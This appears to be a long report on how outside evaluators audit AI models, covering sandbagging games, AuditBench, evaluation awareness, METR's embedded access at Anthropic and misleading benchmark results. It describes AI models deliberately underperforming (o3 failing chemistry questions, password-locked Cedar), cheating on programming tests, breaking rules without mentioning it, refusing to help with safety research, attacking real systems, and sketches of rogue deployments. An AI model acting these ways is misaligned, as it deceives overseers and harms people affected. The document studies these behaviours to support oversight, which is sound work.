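Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence, without asking the agent to find or use it. Some tools that did well on this check did not improve the agent's results.

One reason was that the agent often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the attempts where it could have the model continue plain text, it never did. When it could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

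Some tools also misled the agent. One altered activations to make models more honest, but the models then reported faults they didn't have. The agent pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Another tool supplied summaries of earlier automated tests, many of them about sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model had a goal of self-preservation.

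Even with good evidence, the agent had to think of the right explanation. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only recognised the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found patterns related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was close to the answer, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

The human team in the sandbagging game had a similar problem. Its probes pointed to Cedar, but it still recommended deploying it. Access to activations helps an evaluator less without a tested way to interpret them. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow the gap, so results for a small model such as Haiku 4.5 could underestimate how much internal tools would help a stronger investigator.

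### Why the two studies seem to disagree

AuditBench seems to show that good questions help investigators more than deep access does, while the sandbagging game seems to show the opposite. Much of this conflict arises because the investigators were trying to find different things.

A hidden behaviour can do harm only if the model shows it to some users. A model that flatters everyone will also flatter an investigator, and one that praises only Anthropic's researchers will do so if the investigator claims to be one. One tool had the model write user messages, and some of the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic. The agent tried the same claim and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. A tool that sends the model a hundred varied questions is well suited to finding the right one because, as Sheshadri and colleagues put it in a summary of the work, the agent can't identify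 something it never observes.

Evaluators may never see a withheld skill in a model's answers. Cedar's wrong answers resembled those of an honest weak model, and if the imitation were perfect, evaluators could not tell the two apart by asking better questions. A good answer would reveal the skill, but Cedar gave good answers reliably only when given a password that nobody would guess. Training could make Cedar give good answers without the password.

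The distinction is not absolute. Oak would have shown more of its skill if someone had happened to change the layout of its tool descriptions, and a harmful behaviour could depend on a password as obscure as Cedar's. The depth of access an evaluator needs depends on how easily ordinary inputs can trigger the hidden skill or behaviour.

The studies also scored success differently. Taylor and Bloom describe the search for a hidden objective as choosing among many hypotheses, and the search for sandbagging as weighing evidence on a hypothesis fixed in advance. The AuditBench agent had ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones. It was never given an honest model, so we don't know how many faults it would have wrongly reported in one. The blue team lost mainly because it accused honest models, a mistake that AuditBench doesn't count.

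The agent also lacked fine-tuning access, which was the most useful kind of access in the sandbagging game. AuditBench shows that tools for reading and altering activations often failed to help a small AI agent find hidden behaviours, but it did not test whether fine-tuning would help or whether its black-box tools could find a withheld skill.

### What the studies leave untested

Neither study directly compared levels of access, which would require giving separate teams different access but the same mix of honest and sandbagging models and the same amount of time. We also learn little from them about models that decide for themselves to hold back. The red team built one candidate, Willow, by training a model to follow instructions to underperform and then using reinforcement learning to remove the obvious signs. Willow may be more aware than Cedar that it is sandbagging, but it wasn't ready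 in time for the game.

Neither set of investigators could see the suspect models' training records. The rules of the sandbagging game kept the red team's training data from the blue team. For Cedar, that data paired the password with the strong model's behaviour and its absence with the weak model's, so an evaluator who saw it might have solved the case quickly. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) varied the resources available to automated auditors, including a codebase, but it tested for harmful compliance, cheating on impossible programming tasks and excessive agreement with users, not for withheld skills.

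The access that worked best against Cedar is also hard to get. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that outside testers often lack the deeper access needed to train the models they examine or run probes on them.

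## Outside evaluations of frontier models: the access given and what was found

At the end of the sandbagging game, the red team could reveal which models had been sandbagging. Nobody can do that for a commercial frontier model, but for each outside evaluation we can still ask whether evaluators with less access would have found the same thing.

### A model that failed chemistry questions on purpose

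Apollo Research and OpenAI jointly documented one of the clearest cases of a frontier model underperforming on purpose. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025), they gave OpenAI's o3 model chemistry questions and let it find a document stating that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. In its written reasoning, o3 planned to get some answers wrong to stay under the limit.

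Apollo could have found the drop in performance with black-box access, by asking the same questions without the document and comparing the scores. But this would have worked only because the researchers had planted the motive and knew what to remove. An evaluator facing an unfamiliar model doesn't know what might be prompting it to hold back. A drop can also have other causes, such as a long document distracting the model. o3's reasoning showed that it had failed on purpose, and why. OpenAI shows ordinary users only a summary of that reasoning, so this part of the finding needed special access, but not access to the weights.

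Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal rule-breaking. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of hacking exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that models often broke a rule without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 varies how much reasoning it writes, and it rarely wrote any for the action that broke the rule. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

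Schoen and colleagues also trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, which reduced the rate of these actions from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. But the models' reasoning often included references to possibly being in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when that awareness is absent.

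### When the model recognises the test

Evaluators can try to prevent evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, by making tests realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) simulated the work of a coding assistant inside an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. The study found no confirmed sabotage in four frontier models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research, citing concerns about its direction or about taking part in their own training.

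AISI needed early access to test the snapshot before release, but anyone who can query a model can see it refuse. The absence of sabotage is harder to interpret, because it is weak evidence if the models knew that the work was simulated. Souly and colleagues found that none of the models could reliably tell the simulated transcripts from real ones, but both Claude models could distinguish test scenarios from deployment scenarios when prompted to.

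Eight months later, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported much higher awareness of being evaluated in a newer model. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI has the same problem and now supplements fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

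Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower than AISI's because AISI counts every case in which the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected what it did. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company used tools that read the model's internal activity on transcripts of automated audits, and a second model scored the results from 1 to 10. Anthropic's figure covers only transcripts that scored 6 or more, meaning that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. This was 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

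Anthropic needed access to activations to find that awareness influenced 43% of transcripts. But cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, readers don't know how far to discount the results.

These figures come from tests of how a model would behave. Tests of its capabilities have a similar problem, but making them more realistic helps less, because a multiple-choice virology exam is obviously an exam. The model that scored 30% on 100 virology questions would have needed extra safeguards if it had scored above 50%. Suppose it can hold back only on questions where it recognises a test. If it recognised one on ten questions, it could be hiding at most ten correct answers, so its true score would be no higher than 40%, and the company could release it without the extra safeguards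 and still follow its own policy. If it recognised the test on 96 questions, it could be hiding all 70 of the missing answers, so its true score could be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

But a model's awareness that it is being tested is very weak evidence that it is hiding anything, because honest models recognise tests too. Suppose that 2% of comparable models sandbag, and that all of the sandbagging models and 96% of the honest ones recognise the test. Learning that a model recognised the test then raises the probability that it is sandbagging from 2% to about 2.1%.

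The argument about the ceiling also holds only if the evaluator can detect all of the model's awareness, and reading its written reasoning doesn't guarantee that. Nor does the argument apply to a model like Cedar, which imitated a weaker model by default and didn't need to recognise a test to do so. When a model scores low on an exam, fine-tuning it on a few correct answers is therefore a more direct check than trying to disguise the exam.

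In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. They studied a hacking exercise that AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual hacking safeguards off. The model took actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

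Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of the test. Running the same recognisable test more times would not settle the disagreement.

### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI avoided part of this problem in 2025 by asking how capable a model could become after hostile retraining. It was about to publish the weights of gpt-oss, which would let anyone fine-tune the model and remove its refusals. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

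The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger level in both subjects. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it was not a substantial advance on what was already available. OpenAI considered these results when deciding to release the model.

This finding required fine-tuning access. A test of the original model, with its refusals intact, would have measured capabilities that a determined attacker could exceed. The study didn't have to determine whether gpt-oss was sandbagging, because the score after training was the one that mattered for release. Its main weakness is that a more skilled attacker, or one using later methods, might bring out more capability than OpenAI did.

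Outsiders could check that weakness in two ways. The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed the method before release, and its list of publications includes an October 2025 summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. Since release, anyone with enough computing power has been able to repeat the training without asking permission. With a closed model, the public has to rely on an attempt by the developer or by an evaluator the developer has let in.

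### What evaluators usually get

Two reviews from January 2026 found that few evaluators had anything like this access. Charnock and colleagues describe inconsistent access to models, limited information that evaluators often can't verify, and deadlines of days rather than weeks. Apollo and AISI had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. If a team spends one day getting its software working and another rerunning a failed test, it has little time left to investigate an odd result.

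Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Developers who give evaluators more access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of the work, so an evaluation meant to detect selective reporting may itself contribute to it. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and consider the first to be the best of current practice. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they judge the third and fourth not yet feasible.

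METR had broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal model, that model's raw reasoning, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

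Part of that conclusion required inside information. Testing a public model can show what an agent can do, but whether anyone would notice it doing so depends on the company's internal monitoring. The most capable models were also not necessarily the ones available to the public.

METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn from this pilot without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its information. If a company with alarming results had withdrawn, the report would have covered only the others, and readers would not have known that one was missing. METR also withheld some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment calls.

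### METR inside Anthropic

METR began its work with Anthropic by reviewing the company's documents. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. METR read the draft with and without redactions, asked for more evidence, and received some in writing and some in conversation. Both organisations revised their texts as a result. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally presented its evidence clearly.

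The next review, in May, was harsher. METR (2026) concluded that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI that speeds up AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of a model, but METR thought the survey was weak evidence about risk because of its sample size, wording and broad questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, which Anthropic only summarised. An outsider with only the published text could have criticised the argument, but couldn't have checked the summaries against the underlying evidence.

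Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the material and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, on narrower terms.

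On 5 November, METR published its largest assessment from inside Anthropic, examining how much AI was accelerating the company's own research. The work took about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR.

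*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR reached this estimate without requesting or receiving access to the unreleased models. METR used their benchmark scores, internal training measurements, and explanations from researchers. It also helped to know when each model became available to most employees, because METR could then place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. An evaluator could not have reconstructed that timeline from the weights of the released models alone.

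The records also showed a difference between the public and private versions of one document. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

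Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate, so this is a mild case of selective reporting. It still matters because a company's safety policy can make a decision depend on whether a number crosses a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Questioning, fine-tuning or probing a model would not have revealed what the private version contained.

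Preparing records for an outsider can also lead a company to find its own omissions. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations for cases where Claude had broken into real systems, and disclosed three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company was assembling material for METR when it came across a set of transcripts that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The omission was accidental, and Anthropic discovered it because of METR's request, before METR had read anything.

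### Who decides what gets published

The table compares what evaluators could publish under three arrangements from 2026. The OpenAI terms come from the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which announced agreements with Apollo, METR, the research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire.

| Arrangement | What evaluators can publish | What the company can do |
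|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | An industry-wide report, without company approval | Redact non-public information about itself, or withdraw silently before approving its release |
| Anthropic with METR | Its risk assessments, with no company veto | Require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI with four assessors | Their own findings, within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

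A right to publish conclusions is less useful if the company can redact the evidence for them. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), an article on the French news site Clubic, stressed that Anthropic has no veto over METR's publications. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table describing what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they wouldn't if Anthropic had withheld a result without disclosure.

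Earlier redactions had mattered less. Sato, writing for METR about its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, said the redactions covered some details of a checklist of assurances, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of these redactions affected the conclusions.

Anthropic says it made the November redactions to protect information that could help other companies go faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal."

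Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks relying on private review is a mistake given the current state of the science. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that auditors normally use settled methods to check standard claims, but AI companies' claims about losing control of their models aren't standard, and nobody has settled how to measure that risk. Publishing the evidence would let many researchers debate what it means, while a private review leaves that to a few.

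In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the writer SE Gyges objects to METR as the reviewer, arguing that it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a building with some AI company employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison fails on authority, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. However, METR took no payment for the November assessment, and its ties have not stopped it from publicly criticising Anthropic's reports.

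METR had also worked inside OpenAI before the November agreements. On 22 October it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several previously unknown weaknesses. Finding them clearly required inside access, because a monitoring system that runs only inside a company can't be tested from a public interface.

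Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them, so a dispute at OpenAI is relevant here. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) covers both sides. OpenAI alleges a "breach of trust" and says its investigation found violations of its rules on sensitive information. It denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

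The three researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says the company objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, although dealing with METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The public statements don't establish who is right. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share, and a company can enforce such a rule selectively. Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would make such cases easier to judge.

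### Legal rights of access

All of these arrangements are voluntary. Article 92 of the EU AI Act, however, lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself when a company's documents are not enough to check compliance, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU market. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this and may request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect in August 2026.

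The Act also lets the Commission demand documents and information, so the Commission is one of the few bodies with a legal route to both kinds of evidence. METR or Apollo could use Article 92 only if the Commission appointed them.

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models commit to independent external evaluations, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. The Code requires "appropriate" access, time and information, but Charnock and colleagues note that it doesn't specify what that means in practice. A signatory could argue that a chat interface is appropriate.

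They propose matching the level of access and information to the risk. Black-box access with little information might be enough for a minor update. A large jump in capability would require grey-box access and substantial information. A step change, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation, would require white-box access and comprehensive information. By that standard, the exam in which a score of 50% decides whether a model gets extra safeguards would justify the deepest access, including fine-tuning.

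US law gives outside evaluators nothing comparable. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to give any evaluator access. A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government see leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that government pressure on developers has made this a licensing system in practice. Even so, it doesn't give independent evaluators access.

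Some campaigners want Congress to make outside evaluation compulsory, as does *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary on METR's pilot. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. By early December, Congress had not passed it or the other two major proposals. In Britain, AISI tests models before release by agreement with developers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

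### Objections to deeper access, and the replies

Developers have good reasons to be careful even about access that doesn't expose the weights to theft. Charnock and colleagues point out that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, such as the size of its layers. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without refusals to plan a cyberattack, and an evaluator who works with several companies might unintentionally pass one company's ideas to another.

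Attackers also target evaluators. In its *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. The incidents are a good argument against sending model weights to an evaluator's own servers.

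Security concerns are a weaker argument against the access that evaluators have actually received in 2026. METR's staff use Anthropic's equipment, so Anthropic can keep the material on its own systems and record who opens it. Charnock and colleagues list further precautions from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, document rooms on company premises, and limits on what each person can see. METR (2026) also sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

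Remote access, in which the developer runs the evaluator's tests on its own servers, can also protect the weights. Cryptographic methods might one day prove that the developer ran the agreed test on the agreed model, but Charnock and colleagues think they still need to become more efficient for large computations. For now, remote evaluators have to trust that the developer did so, while evaluators on site can at least look at the logs.

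Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights because evaluators aim to publish what they find. Security measures can stop someone from copying a file, but explaining a finding may require describing the company's training methods. The November assessment dealt with this by giving METR the evidence and the public only the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which the company's board, its executives and in some cases a regulator receive the full report while everyone else gets a redacted version. Outside researchers would still depend on trust as much as before, but someone with power over the company could check whether a redaction hid something important.

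Outside evaluations take time and money, but not much by the standards of frontier AI. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic amount to roughly 1,100 hours of work, more than four times what the blue team had in the sandbagging game. Anthropic's own researchers also had to find data, explain it and negotiate redactions. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard procedures and a single coordinator for each evaluation, so that the two sides don't start from nothing every time. METR's commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026 indicate that at least one large evaluator can get funding.

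Skill may be scarcer than access, since the investigators in both the sandbagging game and AuditBench overlooked or misread good evidence. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said of the Anthropic arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. This is a reason to train evaluators and test their methods on model organisms, but not to withhold fine-tuning, which exposed Cedar with a single demonstration and took less interpretation than the probes did.

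Fine-tuning is also the easiest kind of deep access for a developer to provide without giving up the weights. The evaluator could choose the demonstrations, keep test questions secret until training is over, and specify how many times to repeat the run. The developer would train the model on its own servers and return the scores, the answers and a record of each run. The gpt-oss study came close to this, since OpenAI did the training and METR advised on the method.

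A developer that wants to hide something could sabotage the training, as Roger and Greenblatt warned. As a partial check, the evaluator can supply a password-locked model and have the developer run the same procedure on it. If the hidden skill doesn't come back, the procedure is faulty or the developer hasn't followed it. The developer could still treat the two models differently, so the check works best if someone from the evaluator's team watches both runs in person.

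## Cases of misreported AI results and the records that exposed them

Outsiders can catch a misleading result without inside access to a company if a useful record exists somewhere the company doesn't control. In the best-documented AI cases, they relied on a leaderboard's voting data, published weights, the accounts of people who wrote the test questions, and logs of test runs.

### The Llama 4 model that users could not download

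On 5 April 2025, Meta published the weights of its language model Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena. Visitors to the site type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores, much as chess federations turn game results into ratings. Maverick's score put it in second place.

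In its announcement, Meta credited the score to an "experimental chat version" but did not explain that this was a different model from the one people could download. According to Interconnects' *Llama 4*, many people found that the leaderboard model behaved very differently from Maverick elsewhere, even with the system prompt Meta recommended.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. That version fell from second to fifth place when LMArena adjusted for style. LMArena also tested the downloadable Maverick, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. Score differences between models are often small, as The Decoder points out, so the drop in rank may exaggerate the drop in quality.

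Meta had not clearly broken a rule. heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. LMArena said in a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality on services that were still setting up the new models. That could explain why Maverick did worse on some services than others, but not why the leaderboard had a different model.

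Meta eventually admitted using unreleased model versions, each fine-tuned for particular tasks, to raise its scores on those tasks, according to Fortune (2026). Yann LeCun's remark about fudged results comes from a Financial Times interview about leaving Meta. In The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun also says that Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun had recently said that he had done almost no work on Meta's language models since the first Llama, so some of his account may be second-hand.

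Black-box access was enough to expose the leaderboard score, because anyone could compare the two versions. Meta ran many of its other tests itself, and an outsider would need the company's logs to find out which version produced each score.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that Meta had tested many more versions than it published. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. They became suspicious when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. In the discussions that followed, LMArena told them that some companies were privately testing several variants.

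To count the private variants companies were testing on LMArena, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 random battles between January and March 2025, including the anonymous models' answers about their own identity. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google. A separate leaderboard for models that read images had another 16 from Meta, bringing its total to 43. LMArena published scores only for models that companies released, so a company could test many variants, release the best and leave the other scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues had no access to the final scores of Meta's private variants.

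The paper uses a simulation to estimate how much this practice could raise a score. The simulation gives a family of variants an average score of 1200, generates battles, and records the highest score as the number of variants grows. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. More variants can't produce a smaller expected gain under the same assumptions, so the figures probably come from different versions of the simulation.

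"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a live experiment on LMArena. In March 2025 the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere considered good enough to release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

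LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It noted that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, so the gap was consistent with chance. This is correct, but it doesn't contradict the paper's argument that a company can benefit from chance by publishing only the higher score. LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as LMArena's system could handle, under a policy public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere.

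The main dispute was over the size of the gain. In its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objected that the simulation had mixed up luck in the voting with real differences between variants. It saw nothing wrong with gains from real differences, because a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. Using real Arena data, it estimated that luck alone added about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and it expected further votes to remove that gain.

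### What the best of 27 is worth, and what a second test can show

Both sides' numbers depend on how much scores vary by chance. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, with a true score of 1300, and that luck moves each measured score by a standard deviation of 11 points, about what the margins for the identical Aya copies imply if they are 95% intervals. A single variant scores below 1322, two standard deviations above its true level, 97.7% of the time. The chance that all 27 stay below it is

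0.9772²⁷ ≈ 0.54

So the highest of the 27 scores has a 46% chance of beating 1322. Although the variants are all equally good, the highest score is on average almost exactly two standard deviations above their true level. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a smaller standard deviation, about 5 points. The table shows the expected gain under each assumption.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations | Points, if one standard deviation is 5 | Points, if it is 11 |
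|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

A company testing 10 variants would gain 100 points from luck only if the variants' scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than either estimate. LMArena was therefore right that luck alone couldn't produce the largest gain in the paper.

Real variants differ in quality as well as luck, though. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and luck has one of 11, the measured scores have a standard deviation of about 23 (the square root of 20² + 11²). The highest-scoring of 27 variants would then lead the average by about 46 points. New votes would cut that lead by about 11 points, and the other 35 would remain because voters prefer that variant. But they may prefer it for its emoticons, in which case the score would be a poor guide to how well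 the model does other work.

Retesting the winning variant shows how much of its score came from luck. In the example with equally good variants, its score would fall from 1322 towards 1300 as new votes came in. A company that tested only one variant could see the same fall, but the chance of that much luck in one test is about 2%, so a company whose scores fell this far after release after release would deserve suspicion. Even then, only the company's and LMArena's records could show that the company had tested 26 other variants and what they scored.

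If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena agreed to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. The new votes help correct a score that was high by luck, but the other variants' scores remain unpublished. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. Willison was also disappointed by LMArena's first reply, because the withheld scores would help people judge how well each company was building models.

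### FrontierMath and the 25% score

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%. The research group Epoch AI had created the benchmark with funding from OpenAI, paying mathematicians to write the problems. The first version of Epoch AI's paper, in November, did not mention that funding.

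*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that many of the contributing mathematicians hadn't known about the funding. Its writer believed that most people had expected the questions to stay private, with only Epoch running the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions, owned them, and had the problems and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50. These facts came from contributors' accounts and the terms of a contract, and testing OpenAI's o3 model could not have revealed who had paid for the questions.

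OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath answers doesn't mean that it trained on them, and the company denied using the benchmark's data to guide o3's development. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he says in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout questions.

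A holdout set can reveal memorisation because a model that has memorised the other answers should do worse on questions its developer hasn't solved for it. But with only fifty holdout questions, the standard error on the difference is nearly 7 percentage points for a model that scores about 25% on both sets, so memorisation that added 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it on FrontierMath and got about 10%, whereas OpenAI had reported about 25%. OpenAI's score came from an earlier version of the benchmark with 180 problems, and Epoch's came from a version with 290. With that many problems, the standard error of the difference is less than 4 points, so chance can't explain a 15-point gap.

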